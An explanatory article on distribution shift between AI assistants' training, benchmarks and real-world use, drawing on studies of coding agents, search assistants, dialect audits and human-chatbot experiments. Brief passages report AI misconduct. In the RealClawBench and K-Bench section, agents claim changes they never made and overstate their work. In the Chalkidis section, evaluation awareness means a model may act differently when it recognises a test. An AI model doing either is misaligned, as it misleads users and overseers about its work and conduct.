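# Distribution shift between the training of AI assistants and their real-world use

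## What distribution shift means for an AI assistant

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a large language model trained to answer requests in conversation. Its developer trains it on one set of text and requests, tests it on another, and then releases it to people who send it whatever they like. In statistics, a distribution describes how often each kind of case occurs. Distribution shift is a difference between the requests and circumstances in training or testing and those in real-world use. Distribution shift matters because a test score describes only the cases in the test. An assistant that fails 5% of its test requests may fail 3% of the public's requests, or 15%, and the developer can't tell which from the score alone.

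### Where the training requests come from

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a paper about a large public log of ChatGPT conversations, describes the usual three phases of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text, much of it from the web, where few pages resemble a request to an assistant. Instruction tuning then trains the model on example requests paired with good replies. In an optional last phase, people compare replies, and reinforcement learning pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. Developers also train models on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests, and on conversations with a user simulator, a second language model that plays the user.

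Zhao and colleagues note that, among instruction-tuning datasets, a language model generated the prompts in Alpaca, experts wrote those in Dolly, and a crowd of contributors wrote those in Open Assistant. All of these prompts were produced to fill a dataset, whereas a person using an assistant at home writes because she wants something. She leaves out what seems obvious to her, pastes in a letter from her landlord, changes language halfway through, and moves on to an unrelated problem in the same conversation. Her assistant may also have a search engine or a calendar that the test version lacked.

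### Covariate shift and concept shift

Let x be an input and y the right output. P(x) describes how often each input occurs, and P(y|x), "the probability of y given x", describes which output is right for a given input. Their product is the distribution of all cases, so any shift must involve a change in P(x), P(y|x), or both.

In a covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same, so the assistant receives different requests but the right answer to each is unchanged. (A covariate is an input variable.) In a concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same request now has a different right answer. *Machine Learning Q and AI* (Raschka, 2024) illustrates both with a spam filter. It is a covariate shift if customers start to receive much longer emails from other time zones but the signs of spam stay the same. It is a concept shift if spammers adopt a new strategy, so that features that used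 to indicate an honest email no longer do.

For an assistant, x includes everything the reply should depend on: the whole conversation so far (including the assistant's own earlier replies), the developer's standing instructions, attached documents, the available tools and whatever they return, and the date. y is any reply that a competent judge would accept, and there are usually many. A rush of tax questions before a filing deadline and a new group of users who write in Portuguese are both examples of covariate shift. Concept shift occurs when a legislature changes a tax allowance, so that "how much can I deduct?" has a new right answer, or when the developer changes its own policy on what the assistant should refuse.

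If the date counts as part of the input x, then the same tax question asked in 2025 and in 2026 is two different inputs, each with its own fixed answer, and the tax reform becomes a covariate shift toward inputs dated 2026. This is formally correct but useless in practice, because no older example has a 2026 date. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows more generally that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined when new inputs have no counterpart in the old data. It is more useful to treat two requests as the same input if they differ only in when someone sent them, and to call it concept shift when their right answers differ.

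Textbooks also describe label shift, in which P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. This matters more for the filters around an assistant than for the assistant itself. For example, the share of abusive messages may double while abusive messages look the same as before. Raschka uses "domain shift" for a change in both P(x) and P(y|x). He considers this usually the hardest shift to handle and covariate shift usually the mildest, though he adds that a severe covariate shift can do more damage than a slight change in both.

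The distinction comes from statistics. In 2000 Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed covariate shift in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, and proposed weighting each training example by how common its input would be later. Over the following decade, machine-learning researchers applied this work to spam filters, robot control and brain-computer interfaces. Dario Amodei and colleagues brought the problem into AI safety with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which lists robustness to distributional change as a research problem. Their example is a cleaning robot that learned to clean on factory floors and then uses the same harsh materials in an office. They wanted a system in new conditions to perform well often and to detect when it is performing badly. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025)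 matches particular causes of shift to particular safety problems, so that methods for one can be used for the other.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests an assistant on a set of requests, half of them about coding and the rest about writing or tax.

| Situation | Coding | Writing | Tax | Share of all requests that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in the test | 4% | 2% | 15% | |
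| Mix of requests in the test | 50% | 30% | 20% | 5.6% |
| Mix after release | 30% | 30% | 40% | 7.8% |
| Same mix, after a reform doubles the tax failure rate to 30% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 13.8% |

The 5.6% is the average of the three failure rates, weighted by each task's share of the test: 0.5 × 4% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.2 × 15%. After release, people ask about tax twice as often as the developer expected, and the failure rate rises to 7.8% although the assistant is no worse at any of the tasks. This is pure covariate shift, so the developer can predict the new rate without running new tests, using a method called importance weighting. If P₀ is the distribution in the test and P₁ is the one in use, each old test result gets the weight P₁(x)/P₀(x), which is 0.6 for coding, 1 for writing and 2 for tax. The weighted average of the old results is 7.8%.

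Then the tax reform takes effect. The assistant keeps giving answers that were right last year, and 30% of its tax answers are now wrong. The overall failure rate becomes 13.8%. Reweighting the old test results cannot predict this, because the graders marked those answers as correct. Even with the proper weights, the estimate is still 7.8%.

The two shifts also make each other worse. The new mix alone adds 2.2 points, and the reform alone, with the old mix, would have added 3.0. Together they add 8.2, because people are asking more of the questions that the assistant has begun to get wrong. The two shifts could plausibly happen together, since a tax reform gives people a reason to ask about tax.

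Reweighting has limits even when the right answers stay the same. The categories may be too coarse. The 15% for tax is itself an average over, say, employees with simple returns and landlords with complicated ones, so if the new questions come mostly from landlords, the prediction will be too low. The data may also be too thin. If a topic made up 2 of 1,000 test requests but makes up 10% of real ones, each of those two results gets a weight of 50, and the estimate depends heavily on them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that the variance of such estimates is very large, or even infinite, unless the two distributions are close.

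A change in what users ask is also easier to detect than a change in the right answers. Conversation logs, the stored records of what users and the assistant wrote, contain the requests, so a developer can watch the share of tax questions rise, but the logs don't contain the right answers. Amodei and colleagues therefore call the assumption that P(y|x) has stayed the same both very strong and untestable, and they worry that a system can go wrong silently when the assumption fails. In the example, the extra tax questions would show up in the logs within days, but the wrong answers would show up only when someone who knows the new rules read the replies.

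### When a shift does no harm

Many shifts are harmless, and some lower the failure rate. If the mix in the example had moved from coding toward writing (30% coding, 50% writing, 20% tax), the failure rate would have fallen to 5.2%. A change in the law is harmless if nobody asks about the rule in question, or if the assistant looks up the current text and applies it correctly.

Shimodaira's analysis gives a deeper reason, which Tian (2024) derives in a few lines in *Lecture 3*. Suppose we score a model by the probability it assigns to the right outputs. At any input x, the true P(y|x) gets the best expected score, because every other candidate does worse by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can't be negative. A model that is best at every input is also best on average, however often each input arrives. So if the model is flexible enough to represent the true relationship and has enough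 data to find it, a change in P(x) gives no reason to prefer a different model. A change in P(x) does matter when the model is too simple and has to give up accuracy on some inputs to gain it on others, because the best compromise then depends on which inputs are common. It also matters when some inputs were so rare in training that the model learned them badly. Large language models are extremely flexible, so rarity is probably the bigger problem for them.

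Broad training helps against covariate shift. A model that has read about landlords, Portuguese law and obsolete programming languages will encounter fewer unfamiliar inputs, and what it learned about those subjects still holds. According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), large training sets give models some resilience to mild covariate shift, but performance can drop abruptly when the shift is severe, as with a different language or highly specialised jargon. The ​survey adds that concept shift may require the model to learn the task again. For example, more text from before a legal reform won't teach the model what changed, and may reinforce the old answer.

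How far broad training protects a model from distribution shift is still an open question. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) tested three pre-trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The study tuned copies of each model on WildChat prompts from one period, user group or region, then gave them prompts from another. GPT-4o compared their replies with those of a copy tuned on the matching kind of prompt. Models tuned on the wrong user group lost 88% of these comparisons and won about 2%, and the figures for the wrong region were much the same. The paper concludes that pre-training does not remove the harm.

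The paper's headline figure, a 73% average loss, is the share of head-to-head comparisons lost, and a reply can lose narrowly and still be good. For shifts over time, the results were close, with 44% lost and 37% won, perhaps partly because the better-placed model's training pool also included the earlier months. Oddly, user groups differed less from one another in their prompts than time periods did, by the paper's main measure, yet produced twice the loss rate. The safest conclusion is that a small model tuned on a narrow group of users does worse with other users. A leading assistant's training is far broader, and the experiment doesn't show how much of this disadvantage would remain.

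### Users who adapt to the assistant

Distribution shift can also come from releasing the assistant, because its release changes what people ask. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes this effect mathematically for predictive models in general. It replaces the single fixed distribution with a map D(θ), where θ is the model's parameters and D(θ) is the distribution of cases that appears after the developer releases a model with those parameters. Retraining on the new cases yields a new θ, which changes the distribution again. The paper studies when this loop settles at a model that is optimal for the data its own release produces. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), release can change both the inputs and the outcomes given the inputs, so the loop can produce both covariate shift and concept shift.

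An assistant can change the inputs it receives. One that handles spreadsheets well attracts more of them, including harder ones than its tests contained. There is some evidence that phrasing changes too. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compares annotations of 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 and 1,000 from 2025, and reports that users became less likely to state the action they wanted, by 14.9 percentage points. Šekrst and Karlić think people have learned how much the system can infer. In a small sample of WildChat prompts, Seegmiller and Preum found that later prompts were longer and contained more formatting instructions. Both findings may be true, since a user can describe a format at length and still leave the task implied, but the two collections cover different people and periods.

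Usage can shift because individuals change their habits or because new people arrive with different ones. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which follows users of Bing Copilot and WildChat over time, found that individuals changed fairly little, although users as a group did change. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) supports this, finding that each person's inputs converge over time and that early interactions are associated with later habits. If so, much of the shift a developer sees will probably come from new users.

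Adaptation also happens within a single conversation, because each new input includes the assistant's earlier replies. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analyzed ChatGPT histories donated by 300 people and found that in 18.3% of turns they followed a direction the model had proposed. A new model that makes different proposals will therefore get different follow-up messages, even from the same people with the same aims.

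### The public collections of conversation logs

Studying these shifts requires records of production traffic, the conversations that real users have with a released assistant. Developers hold by far the most records and rarely publish them, so outside researchers mostly rely on three public collections.

| Collection | Period | Conversations | How people came to be in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | April 2023 to April 2024; later release to July 2025 | 1,039,785; later release about 3.2 million | Free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for consent to publication |
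| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April to August 2023 | 1,000,000 | Free use of 25 models on a site for trying and comparing them |
| ShareChat | April 2023 to October 2025 | 142,808 | Users made a public link to a conversation on one of five services |

WildChat's service ran on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing machine-learning models, and did not require an account. Zhao and colleagues think that most users had some connection with the IT community, and that anonymity may have drawn people who wanted to write things they would avoid under their own name. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* reports huge spikes in daily conversations and unique addresses late in the period covered by the later release, WildChat-4.8M, and attributes them largely to non-conversational activity. Trends over time in that part of the data may therefore reflect the activity of scripts rather than changes in how people use the assistant.

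*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the users in its dataset were mostly hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. Nearly half the conversations are with one open model, Vicuna-13B. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the whole dataset as evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models. The requests came from real people, but many of those people were testing the models.

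Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *ShareChat* by searching the Internet Archive for share links from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. They argue that because users decide to share only after having a conversation, the collection avoids the self-consciousness of people who know that researchers are recording them. But it contains only conversations that somebody was willing to publish, and it is lopsided, with 102,740 from ChatGPT and 946 from Claude.

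These differences in selection affect what the datasets contain. OpenAI's moderation tool flags 6.05% of user messages in WildChat as toxic, 3.08% in a sample of LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 2.9% in ShareChat. Writing help accounts for 61.9% of a WildChat sample and coding for 6.7%, while Zheng and colleagues found that most questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M concerned coding and software. The two analyses used different methods, so only the broad contrast is meaningful. Requests also vary by product within ShareChat, where 63.3% of requests to Perplexity, which is built around search, seek information, compared with 34.2% of those to ChatGPT.

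*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026), which pools all three collections to study political requests, stresses that none of them is a probability sample of the people who use AI. A rate measured in one collection holds only for the people whose conversations it contains. The collections also age. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) used a ShareChat release that was downloaded in August 2026 but ends in October 2025. Testing a current assistant on these logs therefore involves a covariate shift of at least about a year, and of three years for LMSYS-Chat-1M.

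## How real requests differ from test prompts

The requests in conversation logs come from people trying to get something done, while researchers usually write, generate or copy test prompts whose replies will be easy to score. The two can differ in wording, subject and the information they supply. The most detailed comparison so far covers coding.

### What programmers leave out

The best-known tests of coding agents (assistants that can read and edit files and run commands) are the SWE-bench family. Each task starts from an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The agent gets the text of the issue and a copy of the code, and hidden tests check whether its fix works. People write these issues for strangers who must find the fault, so they tend to explain a lot. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon et al., 2026) compares these issues with what people type to their own agents.

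The real requests came from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers agreed to record. The team took the first message from each of 5,851 sessions, because SWE-bench also gives the agent only one message, and kept the 1,589 that asked for new code or for debugging. More than half of these contained text that users hadn't written. A language model had written 542 of the messages, nearly all of which were plans by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, logged in place of the user's own words. In another 273, a tool had inserted text, and in most cases the tool was Conductor, a program that wraps the user's prompt. The team dropped both groups, along with 56 messages that were personal templates or little more than a link or a command, which left 718 requests.

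This filter makes sense for studying how people write, but it excludes the model-written plans that the agents in those sessions had to act on. The 718 requests show what users type, which accounts for less than half of these agents' opening messages.

GPT-5.4 then sorted the contents of each request into categories taken from GitHub's standard issue forms.

| Information in the request | Real requests | SWE-bench |
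|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes: what should happen instead | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Bug fixes: steps to reproduce the fault | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Bug fixes: software versions and other details of the environment | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| New features: why the user wants it | 8.9% | 96.1% |

Nearly two-thirds of the real requests (64.2%) state only the problem, compared with 2.5% of the SWE-bench tasks. Most real requests (87%) are casual in style, while 94% of the SWE-bench texts are formal. Real requests are also shorter, averaging 1,427 characters against 1,672 to 2,776 for four coding benchmarks. The gap might be larger if some users didn't paste in long error messages.

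### What happens to the scores

To measure the effect, Kim and colleagues rewrote SWE-bench tasks to look like real requests. They chose 381 tasks that contained every category of information, sorted the sentences by category, and had GPT-5.4 rephrase them casually. They then kept only the problem statement and, in about a quarter of the tasks, some incidental details. One resulting request was, in full, "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command." They left the code and the hidden tests unchanged.

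All seven models tested solved fewer tasks, with an average loss of 6.4 percentage points. Losses ranged from 4.0 points for MiniMax M3 to 8.0 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. Success rates dropped more on bug fixes (9.1 points) than on new features (3.7). Six of the seven models also cost slightly more to run, which is consistent with agents searching the code for information the user left out. None of the seven was a leading model at the time, but within this group, stronger models lost about the same fraction of their score as weaker ones, so there is no sign that the gap closes as models improve.

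To find out which deletions mattered, the team started with the complete requests, rephrased in casual language, then removed one kind of information at a time and tested four of the models at each step. Casual phrasing alone made no consistent difference. On bug fixes, removing the incidental details, the environment and the steps to reproduce the fault lowered scores by 1.8 points in total, which was too little to distinguish from chance. Also removing the description of what should happen instead lowered scores by another 8.0 points, a statistically significant drop for all four models. For new features, removing the user's reason lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, but the drop was clear for only one model individually.

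### Do short requests only add noise?

A developer could argue that vague requests are noisy versions of the test prompts. On this view, the underlying task is the same, every agent does a little worse, and a test with clear prompts still shows which agent is better.

Almost all of the drop in performance on bug fixes came from one missing detail. This fits poorly with the idea that vagueness is noise. If it were, sloppy phrasing should also hurt, and losing one kind of detail should hurt about as much as losing another. The models' ranking also changed. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus, which costs about two and a half times as much per task. MiMo gained 3.7 points relative to Qwen, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 7.3, so the change is probably real but could be small.

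The missing detail changes the task. Suppose a user tells an agent that a function crashes on empty input and asks for a fix. The function could return an empty list, show an error message or fall back on a default value, and any of these would stop the crash. If the user adds that it should return an empty list, only the first is right. In the terms used earlier, the shorter request is a different input x with a wider set of right replies y. SWE-bench still grades replies to it against those that were right for the longer request.

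Some of the 8.0 points may come from how the tasks were graded. At least 45% of the 381 tasks are from SWE-bench Pro, which accompanies each issue with a list of requirements describing the behaviour that the hidden tests check. Kim and colleagues merged this list into the issue before sorting its sentences. When they removed the sentences describing the desired behaviour from these tasks, they probably also removed the description of what the tests would check, so an agent could write a sensible fix and still fail.

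A real user usually has one behaviour in mind and will be unhappy if the agent picks another. Often the best reply is a question, which she could answer in her next message, but SWE-bench gives no credit for asking. The experiment can't distinguish bad guesses that would annoy a user from reasonable fixes that the tests happen to reject. Either way, about 95% of the real bug reports in the sample don't state the desired behaviour, and a test that always states it can't measure how well an agent copes without it.

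The argument that differences between real requests and test prompts are only noise holds for some details. Users who leave out the software version and the steps to reproduce a fault seem to lose little on average, although a particular bug may be impossible to find without those details.

### Short queries to an encyclopedia

In a search system, short requests may even be easier to handle than long ones. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) studied an assistant that searches the Danish National Encyclopedia's roughly 240,000 articles and answers questions from what it finds. If it finds nothing, it declines to answer.

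One study compared 1,000 real queries from a system's logs with three synthetic sets of the same size. GPT-5.2 wrote one set from the text of articles. GPT-3.5 Turbo then rewrote those queries twice, once as keywords and once as natural questions.

| | Real queries | Written by GPT-5.2 | Rewritten as keywords | Rewritten as questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 7.0 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
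| Well-formed sentences | 21.0% | 65.3% | 38.1% | 97.5% |
| Contain a question mark | 29.8% | 85.5% | 10.6% | 98.7% |

Designers of a system that searches articles have to decide how much work it should do before searching. The faster option, hybrid search, combines keyword matching with a search for passages of similar meaning. The slower option, HyDE, has a language model write an imaginary answer first and then looks for articles that resemble it. HyDE took 96 seconds per query from start to finish, compared with 37 for hybrid search.

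HyDE looks much more valuable on some synthetic queries than on real ones. On the synthetic keyword queries, the share for which it found articles was 32.9 percentage points higher than with hybrid search. On real queries the gain was 14.2 points, from 72.2% to 86.4%. The keyword queries are as short as the real ones, so length can't explain the difference. Hussain and Nielbo think the cause is vocabulary. A real user types the name of a topic, such as "Menneskets anatomi" (human anatomy), and keyword matching finds the article. A synthetic query strings together several descriptive terms, such as "impressionism French painting 19th-century style", and fewer of them match the article's own words.

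The difference between real and test queries affects which design looks best. The two researchers built a cascade that tries hybrid search first and calls a language model only if the search finds nothing. On real queries, the cascade scored 0.140 points higher than HyDE on a five-point quality scale and was 31.8% faster. It scored 0.139 points lower than HyDE on the keyword set and 0.048 lower on the GPT-5.2 set, and the two designs nearly tied on the natural questions. A developer who had only the keyword set and cared most about quality would therefore have used HyDE for every query and given real users slower and slightly worse answers. HyDE can make answers worse when a simple search would have worked. Among the real queries for which hybrid search found something, HyDE's answer was worse in 21.2% of cases and better in 19.3%.

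The paper's more dramatic headline claim compares two figures that measure different things. It contrasts over 90% of synthetic queries that seem to need a language model's help with only 27.8% of real ones. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which hybrid search found nothing, while the 90% appears to be the share of synthetic queries for which the model-assisted searches found something. By the first measure, the synthetic sets range from about 21% to 38%, so the real figure falls within their range. The comparison of designs is better evidence, though it comes from one encyclopedia in one language. The scoring also gives the lowest mark whenever the system finds no source, so an assistant that answers from memory in such cases might show a different pattern.

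### When wording alone changes the reply

Kim and colleagues found that casual phrasing did not consistently hurt coding agents' performance, but their rephrased requests kept to fairly standard English. Many people write in a dialect with different grammar. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) describes a way to check whether a chatbot serves these people equally well. The auditor collects requests that suit the chatbot's purpose, rewrites each one in several dialects, and compares the quality of the replies to each version. Outsiders can do this without inside access.

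Rewriting a text in another dialect can change more than its dialect. Earlier audits used a collection of tweets in African American English, paired with versions that crowdworkers had rewritten in standard English. Harvey and colleagues found that the original contained more swear words than the rewrite in over 10% of the pairs, so a model might react to the swearing rather than to the dialect. They instead used Multi-VALUE, a program that rewrites text using grammatical rules recorded by linguists.

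Researchers tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with questions that Amazon had published as examples. They put the questions into five dialects as well as standard American English, and also removed capitals and punctuation and added typos, for a total of 720 prompts. Rufus made significantly more errors on African American, Indian and Singaporean English than on the standard version. Many of the errors came from questions that left out the verb "to be", as is common in African American and Singaporean English. Rufus got 6% of product questions wrong (6 of 108) when they included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", and 69% wrong (25 of 36) when they omitted it, because it searched for other products instead of answering.

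A person would understand both questions the same way, so nothing relevant was missing from the request, but Rufus treated one as a question and the other as a search. The numbers are small, and Amazon may have changed Rufus since. Also, no dialect speakers wrote the prompts. A rule-based program can insert more or fewer dialect features than a speaker would use, and the researchers say that requests from actual speakers would be the best material.

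The wording of test prompts can also mislead researchers. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) tested whether a model's political leaning depends on how the prompts are made. One common method puts topics into a template such as "What is your opinion on [X]?" The alternative he tested has Claude Opus 4.8 write whole prompts after seeing 20 real ones on the topic. He made 2,700 prompts by each method, covering six contested issues and three kinds of request, and sent them to GPT 5.4 mini and Grok 4.3. Three other models rated each reply from −2 (entirely on one side) to +2 (entirely on the other).

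Templates and model-written prompts gave different results for the same model. On prompts meant as neutral requests for information about climate change, GPT 5.4 mini leaned 1.63 points toward urgent action with templates and 0.39 points with model-written prompts. Across all 18 combinations of issue and request in the neutral condition, its replies were on average 0.48 points from neutral with templates and 0.07 points with model-written prompts. Climate change and the war in Ukraine accounted for 85% of the divergence.

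The cause seems to be the phrases that fill the templates. The neutral phrase for climate change was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which a model can interpret as implying that a strong response is needed. The model's apparent opinion is then partly a reaction to a leading question.

The smaller figure may not be the true one. Chalkidis couldn't measure the leaning with real prompts because the public logs held too few of them, with more than 50 for only 7 of the 54 combinations of issue, request and user's stance. But human judges rated the model-written prompts about as likely to come from a person as real ones, and the templated prompts as less likely, so the model-written prompts are probably closer than the templated ones to what users send.

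Language models distinguished the templated prompts more clearly than the human judges did. This raises the problem of evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may respond differently than it would to a user. Chalkidis didn't test whether the models did this.

### Building tests from real sessions

Taking test tasks from real sessions brings tests closer to real use in subject as well as wording. *RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the mix of tasks in existing tests with the mix in 76,155 sessions with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works with a developer's files and tools. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), SWE-bench scored 0.615 and WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, scored 1. The paper's own test, also called RealClawBench, takes its tasks from real sessions and scored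 0.146. Its largest category, at 31.3% of tasks, is answering questions about data or existing code, and fixing code makes up 22.4%. By Kim and colleagues' count, bug fixes make up 86.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the version most often used to compare models.

Real sessions rarely come with a right answer, and they may depend on private files or on something the user said earlier. To build RealClawBench, Lv and colleagues recreated the files that the agent would need, rewrote the user's message as an instruction that makes sense on its own, and wrote a program to check the result. They discarded any task that called for taste or judgment. They ended up with 281 tasks from the 76,155 sessions. The best of 14 models, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 65.8% of them.

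Automatic scoring makes these results easy to reproduce, but the selection and rewriting remove much of what makes real requests hard. The final set keeps roughly the original proportions of task types, tools and conversation lengths. However, the team didn't measure vagueness, which the rewriting was designed to reduce. Of the finished instructions, 91.8% state an explicit constraint, such as a file path or format. The paper presents this as a sign of realism, but the rewriting probably made some of these constraints explicit.

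The scoring programs can also be too literal. In one task, agents had to stop an error message from leaking password-like access codes, and some failed despite a mostly correct repair because they hadn't printed a required confirmation. All the sessions came from employees of one organisation, so the mix of topics may be unusual.

Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) built *K-Bench* from real requests to K-Dense, the company they work for, which runs an agent for scientists. They drew 200 sessions at random from about 18,000 and took each user's first message and any attached files unchanged. In the final set, 70% of the tasks included files. They wrote no answer key. Nine models attempted every task, and three language models graded the results on eight qualities, such as scientific accuracy and communication. A score of 8 out of 10 meant that a scientist in the field would accept the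 work with minor edits.

This preserves the vagueness of the original requests, but makes the scores depend on the judges' opinions. The three judges ranked the models in largely the same order but disagreed about how good the work was. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, 8.04, though two of the three judges put Claude Opus 5 first, and no model reached 8 with all three. Zero, one or two models met the standard, depending on the judge. There is also no human baseline for how a scientist would have scored on the same tasks.

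The judges could at least open the files that each agent produced, which seems to matter a great deal. When Lv and colleagues compared a model judge with human graders on their own tasks, the judge agreed with the graders 31.7% of the time if it saw only the agent's final message, and 81.5% if it also saw evidence of what the agent had done. An agent can claim a change it never made. In K-Bench, the most common fault was claiming more than the work supported, which the judges marked in 31.4% of their assessments.

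Outsiders can't check these results because K-Dense keeps the tasks private. Brueckner and colleagues also dropped 22 of the 200 sessions so that every average would cover the same tasks, all of which the nine models ran to completion. They note that several models decline some requests on safety grounds. K-Bench therefore can't show how models differ on those requests or whether a refusal was justified.

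## What changes when a person holds the conversation

A test prompt usually contains the whole problem, and the tester scores the model's reply. A person using the same model decides how much of the problem to describe, when to stop asking and whether to believe the answer. She cares about the answer she ends up with, which can be right or wrong whether or not the model could have solved her problem.

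Let M be the event that the assistant gives the right answer at some point in the conversation. The chance that the person ends up with the right answer is then

P(right) = P(M) × P(right | M) + P(not M) × P(right | not M).

A benchmark (a standard set of test questions) estimates P(M), the probability that the model gives the right answer, for a user who types in the complete question. A developer who uses the benchmark score to predict a person's score makes three assumptions: that she types in the complete question, that she always accepts a right answer from the model (P(right | M) = 1), and that she never finds the right answer when the model doesn't give it (P(right | not M) = 0). Experiments with human participants contradict all three.

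### Benchmark questions in people's own words

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used benchmark, into conversations. The questions covered conceptual physics, moral judgement and three levels of mathematics. The researchers recruited 650 US workers through Prolific, a site that supplies study participants. Each participant answered some questions alone and others with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Some participants attempted each question themselves before opening the chat, while others went straight to the chatbot. Participants earned a $0.10 bonus for each correct answer. The researchers disabled copy-and-paste, so participants had to retype the question or put it in their own words.

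The team tested the models alone by giving the models each full question, with its answer options, 50 times. The "together" figures below are for participants who went straight to the chatbot. The figures for those who tried the question first were all within 6 points of these.

| Subject | Model | Model alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | GPT-4o | 99% | 78% | 92% |
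| High school mathematics | GPT-4o | 85% | 41% | 70% |
| College mathematics | GPT-4o | 73% | 28% | 52% |
| Conceptual physics | GPT-4o | 97% | 55% | 84% |
| Moral scenarios | GPT-4o | 72% | 73% | 79% |
| Elementary mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 81% | 86% |
| High school mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 45% | 62% |
| College mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 40% | 46% |
| Conceptual physics | Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 46% | 67% |
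| Moral scenarios | Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 79% | 72% |

In mathematics and physics, people with GPT-4o did much better than people alone but 7 to 21 points worse than GPT-4o alone. Llama users roughly matched or beat their model. Averaged over the five subjects, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 10 points when a person used it, and Llama's rose by about 6. The 25-point gap between the two models therefore shrank to 9 points, or to 5 among participants who tried the question first.

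These figures also depend on how the tester runs the benchmark. Many leaderboards make the model reply with a single letter, which prevents it from working through the problem. Scores obtained this way differed from the accuracy of people using the model by 21 points on average, compared with 10 points when the model could reply freely. Even with free replies, the correlation between the model's accuracy on individual questions and that of people using it was only about 0.45. It would have been about 0.9 if both sets of answers had come from the same distribution.

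Chang and colleagues also measured how often a conversation mirrors the benchmark. They counted conversations in which the user's first real prompt closely restated the question, the model replied with an answer, and the user submitted that answer. Only 34% met all three conditions. Allowing copy-and-paste would probably have raised this share. The researchers argue that people with their own questions usually have nothing to copy because the question is in their heads. This seems right for a practical problem but less so for homework or an official letter.

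To see where errors came from, the team looked at questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 trials but that a participant using it got wrong. In 36% of these conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer but the participant submitted a different one. It gave a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%, so most of the loss was in P(M). In 69% of these conversations, the participant's first prompt did not closely restate the question, and participants often left out information needed to solve it, as programmers do when they type requests to coding agents.

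The chatbot still helped more often than it did harm. Participants who tried each question first corrected 54% of their wrong answers when they then used the chatbot, and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. If these rates held for everyone, someone who gets half the questions right alone would get 72% right with the chatbot, while someone who gets 90% right alone would fall to about 86%. The break-even point is a score of about 84% alone. These rates are averages over both models and all subjects, and skilled people probably change a smaller share of their right answers to wrong ones, so the threshold only illustrates how a tool can help most of its users and slightly harm the most skilled.

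### Medical decisions by laypeople

A patient often doesn't know which of her symptoms matter, whereas a user with a mathematics problem can at least see all the numbers in it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study, led from Oxford, of 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants read a description of a patient and imagined themselves in that situation. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

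Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. The study was published in February 2026, but the conversations took place between August and October 2024.

| Responses that included a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
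| Model given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Information was lost at two steps. Between the full scenario and the conversation, the share of responses that included a relevant condition fell by about 26 percentage points on average. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that the first message left out necessary information in 16 of them. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

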